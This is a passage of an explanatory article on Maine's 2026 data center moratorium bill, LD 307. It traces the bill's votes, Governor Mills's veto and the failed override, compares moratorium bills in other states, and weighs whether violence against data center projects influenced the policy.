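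Opponents of the bill cited jobs, national security and local control. Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, told the House that "our enemies are not going to stop putting data centers in their countries". The Maine State Chamber of Commerce asked Mills to veto the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Steven Foster, another Republican, said the legislature too often acted on "fear, not facts" and that people in Jay knew what was best for their town, Kail reported in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*. Ambureen Rana, a Democrat, responded to the case for exemptions by saying that a data center could affect more than the town that wanted it.

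Martindale-Brightwood faced a similar choice, where a developer also promised jobs and the reuse of an idle site. But the town of Jay, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had all written to Mills in support, while most participants in the Metrobloks hearings opposed that project. Foster's argument for local control would have been a reason to approve the data center in Jay and reject the one in Indianapolis.

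### From a placeholder to a veto

LD 307 began in January 2025 as a concept draft, a placeholder with a general title about energy, utilities and technology. Sachs proposed adding the moratorium at a committee meeting on 12 February 2026, and at that stage it would have run until July 2028, according to Route Fifty's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). Matt Harrington, a Republican senator, objected at the same meeting that it "would harm" a data center development. The dates and votes below are mostly from the bill history in LegiScan's *ME LD307* (2026):

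| Date | Step | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January 2025 | The House receives the placeholder bill | None |
| 12 February 2026 | Sachs proposes the moratorium in committee | None |
| 26 March | House accepts the version without exemptions | 80–62 |
| 6 April | House rejects a floor amendment | 29–115 |
| 6 April | House passes the bill and sends it to the Senate | 82–62 |
| 8 April | Senate accepts the bill | 21–14 |
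| 8 April | House votes to enact it | 83–66 |
| 14 April | House votes to enact it again, after a change in funding | 79–62 |
| 14 April | Senate votes to enact it | 21–13 |
| 24 April | Mills vetoes it | None |
| 29 April | House votes on overriding the veto | 72–65 |

The repeated votes help explain why reports that month disagreed. *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature* (Budion, 2026) reported on 9 April that lawmakers had given "final approval". That same day the Senate set the bill aside because the council would cost $95,000. On 13 April lawmakers changed the funding source, so both chambers had to vote again. On 15 April, *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described Maine as the first state to impose a moratorium, then noted that Mills still had to act on the bill.

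Mills wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project in Jay. Central Maine, a local news site, reported that lawmakers had already rejected an amendment Mills had pushed for that would have allowed the project. It was probably the one that failed on 6 April, since LegiScan's history lists no other amendment that the House voted down.

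An override needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In the House that meant 92 votes, and the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) records 72. Supporters had never had two-thirds in either chamber, so the bill depended on Mills from the start. (Kail also reported a Senate vote of 20 to 11 to sustain the veto, which is missing from the bill's history and wouldn't have changed the result.)

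Mills still adopted some of what the sponsors wanted. On the day of the veto, she signed LD 713, which bars data centers from the state's business development tax incentives, according to *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* from the Maine Governor's Office. On the day the override failed, she created an advisory council much like the one in LD 307.

### The second attempt

After the veto, Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, predicted that Maine people would "take matters into their own hands, community by community", Route Fifty reported in *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Local lawmaking followed, though his words could sound like a threat in another context. By mid-November at least eight towns had adopted their own protections, including Wiscasset that month, according to Butts (2026), in *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for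 regulating data centers*, a press release from the state's Senate Democrats.

According to the same release, Senator Nicole Grohoski had resubmitted the moratorium for the legislature that took office on 2 December. The end date is still 1 November 2027, so even if the bill passed quickly in January, the halt would last less than ten months. To take effect immediately, it would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which supporters didn't have in April. Mills is leaving office, so the bill would go to her successor, Hannah Pingree.

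Mills's advisory council released a draft report for public comment in early December (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The recommended rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek, according to *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026). The final report is due by 29 January. As of 5 December 2026, Maine has no statewide moratorium, only a new bill for one and a set of draft rules.

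### How the commentators used the bill

Kantrowitz wrote that Maine was "en route" to a moratorium. That was a fair description on 10 April, since the bill had majorities in both chambers and the governor had said she might support it. The veto proved the forecast wrong but barely weakened his argument about political resistance, because a majority of legislators had voted for a halt and the governor said she favored one too. Kantrowitz missed that a single project with local support could defeat a popular bill.

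The Week wrote that Maine was "set to become the first state to ban" massive data centers, but didn't mention that the ban would be temporary. The sentence's placement is a larger problem, because it appears under a headline about a backlash turning violent and just before a mention of the Festus election. The next sentence quotes Merchant as saying that such developments "signal an escalation in the blowback". A reader would take a vote in the Maine legislature as a milder form of what happened at Altman's house. But the bill had gone through a committee, several recorded votes and a dispute over $95,000, and its main purpose was to give the state time for a study.

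*Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered much the same events but organized them better. It listed Maine's bill and the Festus election as opposition through "democratic channels" and put the firebombing and the Indianapolis shooting under a separate heading for violence, so readers could see that most of the opposition was lawful. Its subheading still said that public opposition had "spurred political action and violence", which treats the motive for the shooting as settled.

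### Whether the shooting could have influenced the bill

The shooting can't have caused the bill, because Sachs proposed the moratorium nearly eight weeks earlier. It could have changed votes, but supporters' share of the votes cast in the House barely changed, from 56% on 26 March and 57% on 6 April to 56% on both 8 and 14 April. The shooting was national news by 7 April, so legislators could have heard of it before the last two votes. It may have moved a few of them in opposite directions, which the totals wouldn't show. The Senate's votes don't allow a before-and-after comparison, because it first voted on the bill two days after the shooting.

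Mills's position is better evidence, because the outcome depended on her. On 2 April, four days before the shooting, Bloomberg Government's *Maine Weighs First-in-Nation Pause on Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that she had signaled support for the pause with some changes. Her veto letter three weeks later took much the same position. The letter doesn't mention Indianapolis, threats or violence. She was running for the US Senate and trailing in the Democratic primary polls, and supporters of the moratorium had helped organize nearly 6,880 letters from the public. If angry opponents of data centers had frightened her, signing would have been the easier choice.

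No legislator is on record citing the shooting. Budion and Kail covered the override debate at length, and neither quotes anyone mentioning Gibson. A legislator could have mentioned him in an earlier debate without a reporter noting it, but reporters would probably have covered an argument that affected the result.

The debate was heated, though, and the chair called the public gallery to order several times. Daniel Ankeles, a Democrat, gave the lobbyists in the building what he called a warning: "This is not over." He also said that environmentalists and others would "fight you with everything we have". That fight turned out to mean another bill, but his words would count as dangerous rhetoric by the standard that some writers applied to Indivisible's phone bank.

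### Moratorium bills in other states

Most of the other states that considered a moratorium in 2026 had also started before the shooting. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, had counted 14 bills in 11 states by mid-March. The North Dakota Legislature's memo *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026) put the number of states at 15 by July. Counts vary with the definition used, and Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs* (2026) included Michigan for a resolution that asked only for a pause in state incentives.

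The proposed halts varied widely in length. New Hampshire's would have lasted one year, while one Vermont bill's would have run until July 2030. Nearly all the bills failed. ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026) found that by mid-June bills in eight states, including Georgia, Minnesota and Wisconsin, had died without a floor vote. Vermont's legislature passed a different moratorium bill, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it because he considered existing rules enough, and the legislature failed to override him.

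On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul's office said the bill was complex and needed more work. On 14 July she instead signed an executive order, which ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) called the country's first statewide moratorium. According to MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*, the order pauses only state environmental permits for projects of at least 50 megawatts. It does not affect local approvals, and it exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The legislature's stricter bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision on 2 September, according to Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*.

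Legislators had much more success with bills about costs. ION Analytics counted 30 new data center laws in 16 states by mid-June. Ten of those laws were mainly meant to protect households from higher electric bills, which was one of the complaints people made in Martindale-Brightwood, and they let construction continue.

### Do bans calm people or reward intimidation?

Abrams, the extremism researcher, argued in June that the state moratorium bills could lower the risk of violence by giving angry people a lawful way to win. Newton had made a similar argument about AI laws. Neither was writing specifically about Maine, and Sachs and her allies defended their bill on other grounds, such as water and electric bills.

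One could argue, on the opposing side, that a ban that follows a shooting teaches people that shooting works, though nobody appears to have published this argument about Maine's bill. If someone fires at a councilor's door in April and governments start halting data centers in the summer, a would-be attacker may conclude that the gunfire helped, even if it had no effect on how legislators voted.

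That danger is real, but it is a poor reason to oppose a moratorium. If officials dropped every policy that an attacker had demanded, a supporter of data centers could have stopped Maine's moratorium by shooting at a house and leaving a note that called for one. Legislators do better to decide as they would have without the attack, and to show the public that they did. Maine's legislators could show this with their committee records from February. It is harder for the Indianapolis council, which passed its moratorium four months after the shooting, though residents there had also been asking for a pause beforehand.

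There is little evidence that bans calm people. Maine is a weak test because it has only about 1.4 million people, or 0.4% of the US population. None of the threats or attacks in the roundups published by July took place there, even though Mills had vetoed a halt that most legislators voted for. But serious incidents were reported in only about seven communities nationwide, so Maine would most likely have had none whatever she decided.

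Opponents also still had lawful outlets after the veto. The advisory council held two listening sessions and took written comments in August and September, according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council* (2026). Opponents could also go to their town governments, and they won in at least eight towns.
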